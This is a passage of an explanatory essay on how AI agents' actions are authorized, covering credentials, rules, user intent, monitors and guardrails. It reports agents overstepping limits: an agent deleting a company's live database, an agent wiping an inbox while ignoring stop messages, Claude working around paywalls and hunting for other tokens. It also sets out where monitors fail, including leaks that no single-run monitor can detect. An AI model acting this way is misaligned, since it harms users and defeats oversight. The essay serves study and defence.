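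Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been more limited. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, and that this one had the widest scope because the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear. Both are partly right. According to Railway's *Public API*, a project token works only in a single environment. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, notes that there was no way to limit a token to particular operations. Even the narrowest token for managing the live system's domains could therefore have deleted that system's volumes.

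They also disagreed about the backups. Crane believed that these had gone with the volume, and restored the service from a copy that was three months old. He had good grounds, because Railway's *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion had only made them *look* unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. Neither account makes clear which copy Railway used. What is established is that Railway recovered the data. Its chief executive told ABC News that this took 30 minutes from the time he and Crane were in contact, as Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, and Crane confirmed it. That was about two days after the deletion. (Some news reports also got the companies wrong. Leib attributes Cursor to Railway, and Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, attributes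 it to Anthropic. It was the product of a separate company, Anysphere.)

So the provider could reverse a deletion that the customer could not. As in the supplier's case among the anomalies, recovering the data did not undo all the consequences. On the Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

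Railway has since given deletions through the API the same 48-hour delay as those in the dashboard. In one respect this is a better repair than a prompt, because no layer has to classify the request correctly. If an agent, a script or a person deletes more than intended, there are still two days to notice. However, the delay applies only to deletion. In May another customer lost a database, and the support reply in muckenhammer-create (2026), *Production Data Loss*, distinguished deleting a volume, which has the delay, from wiping it, which apparently does not.

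## What counts as allowed

An agent's action can be "allowed" in at least three senses: the agent's credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, make it possible; a written rule permits it, or at least doesn't forbid it; or the user's request covers it. When PocketOS's agent deleted the company's database, its access token let it do so and the rule it later quoted didn't forbid it, but nobody had asked for a deletion.

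K is the set of actions that the agent's credentials make possible, R is the set that the written rules permit, and U is the set that the user's request covers. An action should normally be in all three sets before it runs, but none of the sets has to contain another.

| Action | Possible (K) | Permitted (R) | Requested (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the live database while working in staging | yes | yes | no |
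| Send an email when the user asked for a summary of their calendar | yes | yes | no |
| Pay the 89-dollar refund a customer asked for, when the limit is 75 | yes | no | yes |
| Open a file the task requires, with a token that doesn't cover it | no | yes | yes |

The email and refund examples come from Google Cloud's documentation, with the added assumption that no rule forbids the email. A remote service can test whether a token works, and a policy engine can look up a rule. U is harder to check because the user has typed only a sentence or two, and a layer has to infer the rest. U also depends on whose request counts if several people instruct the agent. A request that covers each of several actions individually may not cover the combination.

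### When a restriction looks like an obstacle

In the last row of the table, the user wants the agent to have the file, so looking for another way to open it can seem helpful. But whoever limited the token may have meant to keep the agent out. Error messages often don't show whether access failed because of a fault or because somebody chose to block it. Anthropic describes one of its own agents hitting a login error and then searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. PocketOS's agent had found its token after similar trouble.

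Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the same tendency on real websites. Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own page-fetching tool. The company found minimal real-world impact. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* reports that Claude requested a token for a vote-count dashboard that normally charges for its data. If a server gives a token to any program that requests one, the data is in K for everybody, although the publisher still expects people to pay.

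A refusal can be more explicit. When the monitor in Claude Code blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method rather than work around the block. The agent can no longer mistake the prohibition for a technical fault, though the instruction still relies on its cooperation. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

### How often agents exceed a request

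*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents keep to U. Its test, AuthorizationBench, was published in October 2026 and contains 286 executable tasks. Of these, 44 are based on documented cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. The other 242 are variations that change the setting, the consequences or the pressure on the agent.

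Each task has an *authorization contract*,

A = (I, C, O),

where I is the user's instruction, C is a set of completion criteria, and O is a set of actions outside the user's authorization. A run completes the task if it meets at least one criterion in C. It is out of authorization if the agent performs at least one action in O. The two judgements are independent, so an agent can succeed at a task and still exceed its authority. In one example, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent posts a reply containing sensitive code from the user's account, and then reports the correct fix.

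The test environment deliberately leaves the actions in O possible. For example, an agent may be able to delete the files in its workspace even though nobody has given it permission. If access controls blocked every such action, the test would measure the controls and not the agent's understanding of its instructions. The agent can complete each task without exceeding its authorization, and it can contact a simulated user at any time. The user rejects any proposed action in O but doesn't volunteer where the authorization ends.

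The researchers ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three hosts, which they call *harnesses*. Of the 6,864 runs, 19.2% were out of authorization, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. Among runs that completed the task, the rate was 19.1%, so a high completion rate is little evidence that an agent keeps within its authority. A language model judged the runs, and a person who labelled 100 of them agreed with its verdict on authorization in 97.

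The tasks imitate situations in which an agent had already gone wrong, so the results don't support Zhang and colleagues' claim, at least for ordinary use, that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. The rate in a random sample of work could be much lower. It could also be higher, because the judge looked only for the actions listed in O and could miss other ways of overstepping. The tasks are also short, and an agent that works for hours has more opportunities to lose track of its instructions.

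Extra reasoning made almost no difference to the rate of overstepping, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The rate rose for some combinations of model and harness and fell for others, by up to 5.9 percentage points, but none of these changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. One plausible explanation is that thinking longer can't reveal limits the user never stated. The harness mattered for at least one model. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs with two of the harnesses and in 18.9% with the third, so the same model can treat different actions as allowed when the surrounding software changes.

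The researchers also compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the pressure on the agent. In one version, a planted message either ordered the agent to overstep or misrepresented its authority. In the other, the pressure came from ordinary circumstances. Agents overstepped less often with the planted message (17.6%) than with ordinary pressure (23.5%), perhaps because developers have worked hard to make agents resist planted instructions. Another 91 pairs differed in whether the forbidden action would directly harm safety or privacy, which had no reliable effect overall.

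Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they consulted the user before completing the task, and in 21.6% of other runs. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and type of task. This doesn't establish that asking prevents overstepping, because a model that is cautious in a given situation may both ask more and do less.

### A monitor that looks for consent

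In Claude Code's auto mode, a monitor decides whether an action can run without asking the user. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's bare tool calls. Anthropic also tried a version without the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for, because it had no record of their requests. Adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the monitor worse at catching *overeager* actions, which go further than the user would approve.

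Under the monitor's instructions, only the user's words authorize an action, and anything the agent chooses by itself is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is a question, so it doesn't authorize a fix. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the monitor should block the cancellation, because the job may belong to somebody else.

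The monitor also applies written rules. More than twenty default rules describe actions to block, such as disabling logs or changing shared resources, and a few exceptions permit routine steps, such as installing packages the project already lists. The monitor checks the block rules first, then the exceptions, and then the user's intent. A clear enough request can apparently override most block rules, but not the ones Anthropic calls hard denies, which cover sending code or secrets to outsiders. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

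The monitor works in two stages to avoid slowing down every action. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons more carefully about the same information. Anthropic tested both stages on three collections of actions.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
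| Dangerous actions missed, of 52 real overeager ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most of the false blocks but added false allows. The 17%, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is based on only 52 actions. If that means nine misses, a 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because it came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. Anthropic used the same collection to tune the first stage, so the 6.6% may be too favourable.

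In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent tried to overwrite the branch's history. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier. Giving the monitor more facts about the repository wouldn't necessarily prevent these errors, because they are about how much the user's words authorise. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

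Asking the user instead can also give weak evidence that they want an action, because they may approve it out of habit. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic, but most of the prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace the text of one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). The testers caught only six that auto mode missed. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

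This is good evidence that people stop reading prompts, but weaker evidence that a monitor understands authorization better than a person does. The commands were obviously dangerous, so the testers needed attention more than the ability to judge an ambiguous request. The project also wasn't theirs, and people protecting their own work might do better. The 89% isn't an update of the 83% of 52 overeager actions that auto mode caught, because those actions had some connection to the user's request.

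Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, using a language model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The rates aren't directly comparable, because a user may reject a plan simply because it is poor. But a plan lets the user correct the agent's interpretation of the whole request, which a prompt about one command hardly does.

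Users can avoid prompts by writing rules, but these rules often allow far more than the user intended. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules allowed the agent to run any program in a language such as Python, and such a program can do almost anything the user can. Auto mode ignores rules this broad while it is on.

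### Separate checks for intent and rules

Google Cloud's semantic governance checks R and U separately. It intercepts the tool calls that a model proposes, and a language model compares each call with what the user asked for and with constraints that an administrator has written in plain English. A call must pass both checks. Google's usual access controls still determine what the agent's credentials make possible, so an action can run only if it is in K, R and U.

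Semantic governance differs most clearly from auto mode when a user asks for something the rules forbid. In auto mode, one model weighs the user's request against the block rules, and a clear request can override them. In semantic governance, a request can't override a constraint. If refunds above 75 dollars need a person, the service blocks the 89-dollar refund however plainly the customer asks. That suits a company whose customers give the agent instructions, but a developer working on their own project would often want the option to override a rule.

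Separate checks should also make errors easier to fix. If the call doesn't match the request, the user can clarify the request, but only an administrator can change a constraint. The service returns a written reason for each refusal, which the agent can pass on.

Each check still depends on information that may be missing from its input. One of Google's sample constraints allows shipping only to addresses that have already been validated. The checker receives the conversation, the list of tools and the proposed call. If the validation is recorded only in a customer database, the conversation may not show whether it happened. The intent check depends on how specific the request is. Google's example of a user whose agent might be hijacked begins with an instruction to read new emails each morning and "process what you can", which is a natural request to make of an assistant but rules out almost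 nothing.

Administrators can turn off the intent check, so that decisions depend only on the constraints. An employee who reads only that semantic governance approved a call can't tell whether the service compared the call with the request. Google's overview gives no error rates for either check, so the service's accuracy can't be compared with auto mode's.

### Rules that users write in advance

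Another approach is to ask users for general rules before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August with 113 people who didn't work in software. They all supervised the same simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. It proposed 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying access to an airport lounge, went beyond those tasks.

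One group approved or refused each action individually. For a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. The third group chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

| Arrangement | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
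|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% |
| Model refers some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 54% |
| Own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% |

After statistical adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference wasn't reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let almost all the necessary actions through and felt about equally in control.

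The main reason is that most of the rules only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when they were prompted later, they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when prompted, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Even for private information, which none of the assigned tasks required, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". Choosing "ask" was reasonable, because they didn't know what the agent was going to propose.

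Why they approved so much is less clear, and Yan doesn't claim to know. When a prompt appeared for an overreaching action, people with their own rules approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups. Nearly everybody approved one of the seven actions, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome. Without it, the rates are still 61%, 32% and 40%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people with their own rules saw prompts only for categories they had set to "ask".

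The study judges failures by comparing each action with the original tasks, but a user who approves an extra action has arguably extended the request to cover it. If so, many of the 133 approvals were decisions the participants were entitled to make. Stronger evidence of a problem comes from questions they answered before the day began. Of the 56 prompts about actions that the same participant had earlier said the assistant should never take, participants approved 24. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or just clicked through the prompts.

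The study is limited by being a simulation, in which nobody could lose real money or messages. It also wasn't fully randomised, because Yan recruited extra participants for the group with rules after the initial assignment. The result was similar in the original sample, but that sample had only 16 people in the group with rules.

Consultation may reduce unrequested actions much less than AuthorizationBench's result suggests. The benchmark's simulated user refused every out-of-scope proposal, while Yan's participants approved between 40% and 67% of such proposals, depending on the arrangement. An agent that asks before exceeding its instructions is still better than one that doesn't, because the user gets to decide.

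### Rules that don't survive the conversation

A permission system keeps a rule until somebody changes it, but a rule that a user types into the conversation has to reach the model again each time the model chooses an action. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation is too long, the host leaves out or summarises earlier parts. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what happens to rules when the host does this.

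Suppose a user tells an agent not to delete release files unless a particular check passes. After many more messages and tool results, the rule can fail to reach the model in three ways.

| Failure | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Eviction | Nothing about the rule |
| Weakening | An instruction to clean up files when appropriate |
| Misbinding | The complete rule, attached to a different set of files |

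Let A(p) be the set of actions that the original rule p permits, and p′ the version that reaches the model. The new version is *sound* if

A(p′) ⊆ A(p),

meaning that it permits nothing the original forbids. Weakening breaks this condition, and an agent that follows the weakened rule faithfully can commit a false allow. A summary can also make a rule stricter, which leads to false blocks. Misbinding is harder to notice because the wording may be intact. It also has the weakest evidence of the three in Santos-Grueiro's experiments.

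To test where rules get lost, Santos-Grueiro used records from two kinds of agent work: customer-service tasks in AutoGen, a framework for building agents, and programming tasks in OpenHands. The tests placed the same rule either in a protected position, such as the agent's permanent instructions, or in an early message of the ordinary conversation. They then increased the pressure

ρ = T / B,

where T is the amount of other material competing for space and B is the space left for it once the rules have been accounted for. At ρ = 1, the material exactly fits.

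Rules in the protected position survived at every pressure tested, up to ρ = 3, but rules in the ordinary conversation often did not. One AutoGen setting dropped these rules from ρ = 0.75 onwards. Another, which keeps the beginning and end of a conversation, preserved 43% of them at ρ = 0.5 and none at ρ = 3. In OpenHands, these rules survived at lower pressures. At higher pressures, a setting that keeps recent events dropped them, and a setting that writes summaries weakened them. Some settings with no limit kept every rule, but only by exceeding the space available.

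The pressure was artificial. In the original records, ρ never rose above 0.044 for AutoGen or 0.113 for OpenHands, so none of those conversations was close to full. The experiment shows how these settings treat rules when space runs out, and it gives no estimate of how often that happens in practice. Losing a rule also doesn't mean that the agent will break it. In a separate test of 90 runs with five models, no agent proposed an unsafe action, even when the rule was missing or damaged. A model may have no reason to do the forbidden thing, or may consider it a bad idea anyway. (Ninety runs without an incident are still compatible with a rate of a few per cent.)

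Preserving the rules is simple as long as they all fit in the available space. When they don't, some systems include as many as they can and carry on. In 25 of 48 cases designed to overload the space, two common methods of preserving rules silently continued with an incomplete set. When Santos-Grueiro added a check before the model ran that all the applicable rules fitted, both methods instead failed closed in those 25 cases, which interrupted the task.

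A well-known example of a lost rule comes from Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she posted that the open-source agent OpenClaw had deleted her inbox, although she had told it to ask for confirmation first (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*). In a post that Willison quotes, Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the host summarises the conversation to save space, and she wrote that this process lost her instruction.

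By this account it was an eviction. No number of trials on her small inbox could have revealed it, because that inbox never filled the available space. CrowdStrike's twelve tests with wildcards had the same weakness. The instruction was also easy to lose. It was part of the ordinary chat, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, and the agent said afterwards that it would store the instruction as a permanent rule.

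Compaction may not be the whole explanation. While the agent was deleting emails, Yue sent it several messages telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer. Those messages were new, so the loss of an earlier instruction doesn't explain why they had no effect. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had already removed the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something. The reports also differ on the damage. Goldman says Yue lost the entire inbox, while Windows Central says she lost a large part of it.

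Throughout the incident, the agent's credentials let it delete mail. Yue's instruction had narrowed U, but K stayed the same. The agent only had to make suggestions, so an account that could read messages but not delete them would have enforced the same limit outside the conversation, where a summary couldn't remove it.

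## Actions allowed one at a time and forbidden together

A user's permission usually covers a whole task, while a guard usually judges one tool call at a time. The guard in *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), for example, judges a single proposed call using the user's request, the policy, the tool's description and the visible part of the current state. If every call passes, the system in effect treats the whole task as permitted. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) show in *Local Allow, Global Deny* that actions can each pass their own check and still, in combination, violate what the user authorised. They call this *compositional authorization failure*.

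### Disclosures that add up

In the simplest case, each action is allowed but their total exceeds a limit. A user may be happy for an assistant to share some of their calendar, but not to share it piece by piece until the recipient has most of it. Pandey and colleagues gave an agent based on the open-weights model Qwen3-30B a calendar task with a limit on total disclosure, and ran it 60 times under each of three arrangements. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 runs (37%, 95% interval 26% to 49%). A guard that compared each action with the declared purpose left 20 failures, a difference that could easily be chance. A composition-aware guard, which kept a running total and refused actions once the total passed the limit, left none.

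That last result is close to guaranteed, because the guard enforces the same limit that defines a failure. The researchers present it only as confirmation that the guard works as designed. Two other results are more informative: the guard blocked none of 120 harmless runs, and checking single actions against the purpose made no measurable difference. The failure also depends on the model. Another agent, based on Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

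A guard that keeps a running total must keep it for as long as the permission lasts. In a test in *It Takes Two* (2026), the share of personal details that a small model had disclosed inappropriately at least once rose to about 26% after 48 tasks. A guard would miss this kind of accumulation if it reset its total every session instead of carrying it over.

### Two proposals that give away a secret

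A longer memory doesn't help with the main example in *Local Allow, Global Deny*. A user asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting next week. The assistant may reveal when the user is free or busy, but not why. Here are two runs with different calendars:

| | Run a | Run b |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Find a time for a team meeting | The same |
| Slots 10 and 11 | Free | Free |
| Another slot | Busy | Busy |
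| Reason that slot is busy | An ordinary meeting | A confidential interview |
| Actions | Read the calendar, work out the free slots, propose one | The same |
| Slot offered | 10 | 11 |

Each proposal is proper by itself, because the assistant offers a free slot and mentions nothing confidential. But suppose it always offers slot 11 when the busy slot is an interview, and slot 10 otherwise. Anyone who knows this pattern can tell from the offer whether the busy slot is an interview. The messages are the same whether the assistant is following a planted instruction or just has an odd way of choosing between equally good slots.

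### Properties of one run and of a pair of runs

A *run* is everything an agent does in one episode, in order. A property of one run is a set P of acceptable runs, and a system satisfies it if every run the system can produce is in P. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of never writing to the network after reading a file. Ordinary access control is also a property of one run. An inspector can check each run without knowing what the system does in other runs.

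Some requirements apply to a whole set of runs rather than to each run separately. If a service must respond within a second on average across all its runs, a slow run is acceptable as long as enough others are fast. Clarkson and Schneider call this kind of requirement a *hyperproperty*. It is a *2-safety* hyperproperty if every violation can be demonstrated with at most two finite runs, whatever else the system does. The calendar requirement is a 2-safety hyperproperty.

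To write it in symbols, let t be a run and define:

- low(t): the inputs that aren't sensitive, such as the request
- hi(t): the sensitive context the agent may read, such as the full calendar
- D(hi(t)): the part of that context on which the purpose lets a disclosure depend, here which slots are free or busy
- α(obs(t)): the features of the agent's disclosure that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered, any reason given and the recipient

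A set S of runs satisfies the purpose condition if, for all t and t′ in S,

low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⇒ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

Under this condition, two runs with the same request and the same authorised view of the context must disclose the same thing. Runs a and b have the same request and the same free and busy slots, but their offers differ, so together they violate the condition.

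### Why a monitor of single runs cannot catch the violation

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that judges one run at a time and never raises a false alarm detects no violation of this condition. The proof is short:

1. Take any run t, and imagine an agent that can produce only this run. The only comparison is then between t and itself. Since α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t)), the agent satisfies the condition.
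2. An alarm about t would therefore be false, so a monitor that never raises a false alarm has to accept t.
3. This holds for every run, so the monitor accepts all of them, including both halves of every violating pair.

The proof holds however the monitor reaches its decisions, so a more capable model or a more detailed log would not help. In the earlier overwritten-report example, the monitor could have caught the error if somebody had told it that the file existed. Here the missing information is what the assistant would have offered if the calendar had been different, which a log of its actual offers can't contain.

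### What one run can reveal

Most of what users want from a guard doesn't have this problem. Pandey and colleagues distinguish eight types of failure, and a sufficiently informed monitor can catch seven of them from a single run. They also rate six existing guardrails by which types each design could cover.

| Type of failure | What the monitor has to record | Guardrails whose design covers it |
|---|---|---|
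| An action outside the user's task (intent) | The task | Task Shield, RTBAS, CaMeL, Fides, SAFEFLOW |
| Use of data under the wrong purpose label | Purpose labels | RTBAS, CaMeL, Fides, SAFEFLOW |
| Output from a forbidden source | Where data came from | RTBAS, CaMeL, Fides, SAFEFLOW |
| One disclosure beyond the user's consent | Consent for each action | CaMeL, Fides, SAFEFLOW |
| Use of delegated authority without a fresh check | Who holds the authority and whether it is still valid | CaMeL, Fides, SAFEFLOW |
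| Disclosures that exceed consent in total | A running total | Fides, SAFEFLOW |
| Labelled data reaching a forbidden output | Where data goes | Fides, SAFEFLOW (with some false blocks) |
| A disclosure that depends on something outside the purpose | A second run | None |

The sixth guardrail, asking a person to approve each tool call, covers none of the eight. A person will stop some bad actions, but the rating is based only on what a mechanism records.

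The researchers did not run any of this software. They read each design and gave it the most generous rating they could justify, so the real products may do worse. For instance, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL can keep treating a value as trusted even when that value depends on an untrusted condition. The rating in the last row is more certain than the others because it follows from the theorem. A guardrail could do better there only by comparing runs or accepting false alarms.

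*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) had already described this limit in Fides. Fides labels confidential data and tracks where it goes, which stops an agent from copying it into a message to the wrong person. It doesn't stop an observer from inferring something from the agent's decisions. The paper calls a stronger rule "too restrictive" because it would essentially forbid an agent that had read anything confidential from sending anything public afterwards. Under that rule, the scheduling assistant couldn't propose a time after reading the calendar.

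### Building examples and showing them to judges

Pandey and colleagues wrote a program, AL-Synth, that constructs such failures automatically. A person supplies the policy, a model of the available actions and a description of what a monitor can observe. AL-Synth searches for the shortest sequence of actions in which every step passes its local check but the sequence as a whole violates the policy without the monitor detecting it. It uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true.

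For the purpose condition, AL-Synth places two copies of the system side by side and requires their requests and authorised views to match but their disclosures to differ. Any solution is a pair like runs a and b. Clarkson and Schneider had already proved that any 2-safety requirement on a system is equivalent to an ordinary one-run requirement on two copies of it.

AL-Synth agreed with an exhaustive search on small models for all 72 combinations of failure type and monitor. This is good evidence that the program solves the problem it is given, but not that the problem resembles a real deployment. A language model's choices are hard to write down as a transition system. *PACE* (2026) makes a similar point about code analysis, since a tool's code may not describe how the agent will choose the tool's inputs.

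They then showed the calendar failure to nine language models acting as judges. Each received ten variants of the scenario three times.

| What the judge received | Eight of the judges | The remaining judge |
|---|---|---|
| The violating runs, one action at a time | Blocked 0 of 30 | Kimi-K2.6 blocked 3 of 30 |
| An obvious violation, one action at a time | Blocked 30 of 30 | Also 30 of 30 |
| Both runs together | Flagged 30 of 30 | Llama-4-Maverick flagged 17 of 30 |

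Kimi's three blocks probably reflect general caution, since it also blocked one of 30 harmless examples. By the theorem, a judge that had to avoid false alarms was right to approve each action, so the first row shows a limit of the arrangement, not nine mistakes. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks because the study reports no trial with a harmless pair, and a judge that objected to every pair would also have scored 30 out of 30.

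Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not leak in this way in 80 scheduling episodes (95% upper bound 3.7%). The first analysis found a statistically significant leak, but only because the program used to detect leaks counted a chance difference in wording when the slots offered were identical.

The clean result isn't proof of general discretion. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on tasks such as sending a colleague the office supplies from a shopping list that also held personal items. The agents disclosed something inappropriate in 67.9% of cases on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 46.2%. The rates are high partly because the researchers selected scenarios that had made other models leak. A guard could in principle catch these failures by reading a single message. For current agents, they are probably a more urgent problem than failures that appear only when actions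 are combined.

### Living with some false alarms

The theorem depends heavily on forbidding false alarms, which it defines strictly. Suppose the guard requires the assistant to offer the earliest free slot. The guard can check this rule from one run, and the offer can't reveal why another slot is busy because it depends only on which slots are free. The guard would block run b, and few users would mind, but the theorem counts this as a false alarm because an assistant that offered slot 11 regardless of why the other slot was busy would leak nothing.

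Schneider made the general point in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor watching a single run can't enforce an information-flow policy exactly, but can enforce a stricter policy that implies it. The stricter policy also forbids some harmless behaviour. For scheduling, it forbids little. It would forbid much more for an agent that drafts a status report, because a rule that fixed the report's content in advance would leave the agent with little to do.

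The user could also withhold the reasons from the assistant. If the calendar tool returns only free and busy times, the offer can't depend on anything else in the calendar. Pandey and colleagues point out that their theorem covers detection, not this kind of prevention. But the assistant loses some useful information, such as which appointment would be easy to move.

A guard can also create the second run itself. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) describes monitors that construct runs for comparison. A scheduling guard could replace the interview with an ordinary meeting, run the assistant again and see whether the offer changes. Some guards outside the survey already use a similar method against planted instructions. Before each tool call, AttriGuard reruns the agent with the commands in outside text weakened,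 and blocks the call if the agent no longer makes it. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this stopped every attack in a fixed set and roughly doubled the number of tokens (units of text) the model processed.

Comparing runs shows what influenced an action, but not whether that influence was allowed. If a user asks an agent to pay Alice and the agent looks up her account number, the payment ought to depend on the result. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built 24 such cases and matched each with an unauthorised action, such as paying someone else. AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The cases were chosen to be difficult, but they show that a guard needs information about which influences are legitimate.

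### Who decides what the purpose covers

In the purpose condition, D contains that information, and a person has to write it. "Share when I'm free" is an unusually clear instruction, but if the user would also let the assistant protect the hour before an interview, the offer may depend on the interview, and run b could be what they wanted. The theorem holds for any choice of D and α, but a wrong choice makes an auditor flag harmless pairs or miss harmful ones.

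*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) avoids the need for such a policy for every task by comparing an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys instructions in outside content. The agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the reference agent. This isolates the harm that planted instructions add. But if the ordinary plan already chooses slots according to the reason, the reference agent leaks too, so the assistant still counts as secure.

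*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) uses a different definition of "purpose", in which an action is for a purpose if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose. Under this definition, one log is sometimes enough to prove a violation. For example, if an X-ray already makes a diagnosis clear and the doctor still sends the patient's record to their own private practice, the transfer wasn't for diagnosis. Runs a and b would not be violations, however, if both slots suit the meeting equally well.

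### Agents that act at random

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness. An assistant that tosses a coin between slots 10 and 11 reveals nothing about the interview, yet two of its runs can differ exactly as a and b do. For such an agent, Pandey and colleagues replace the purpose condition with one about probabilities,

Y ⊥ H | low, D(hi),

where Y is the policy-relevant disclosure and H is the context outside the authorised view. Given the request and the free and busy slots, the reason must not change the probability of any offer.

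A single pair of runs can't settle this. Suppose the assistant offers slot 11 in 50% of runs when the other appointment is an ordinary meeting and in 60% when it is an interview. A standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 390 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 50% and 51%, it needs about 39,000 of each. Pandey and colleagues show that no finite number of runs is enough for every possible agent, since the difference can always be smaller.

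Calendars are a fairly easy case, because a slot is either free or busy and an auditor can repeat the same pattern as often as needed. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that if the authorised information varies continuously, no test can limit false alarms for every distribution and still do better than guessing. In that case, an auditor has to make assumptions about how the agent behaves.

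A monitor watching a real assistant would rarely see enough matching weeks to run such a test. An auditor can create such weeks with invented calendars before the assistant is deployed, but would have to repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model.

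## Who counts as the user

A rule about what a user permits works only if the layers agree on who the user is. Suppose a secretary sits down at a computer where a manager is already logged in and asks the company's AI agent to pay a supplier's invoice. The agent reads the invoice and sends a request to the bank from a *service account*, which belongs to a program rather than a person. This one request involves four identities.

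| Identity | In this example | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Person typing | The secretary | Nowhere |
| Account owner | The manager | In the login that the host receives |
| Service account | The payments agent | In the login that the bank receives |
| Author of a document | Whoever wrote the invoice | At most in the text that the model reads |

Let uᵢ(q) be the identity that layer i treats as the user behind request q. The host treats the manager as the user, while the bank treats the payments agent as the user. This difference is harmless if the people who write each layer's rules know which identity that layer receives. If they don't, a bank limit of $10,000 per user per day will apply to all the managers combined, because their payments come from one account. If the company then gets the limit raised to cover everyone's payments, a single manager can spend the whole amount.

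### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what happens when a program uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. The story, which Hardy called "nearly true", took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

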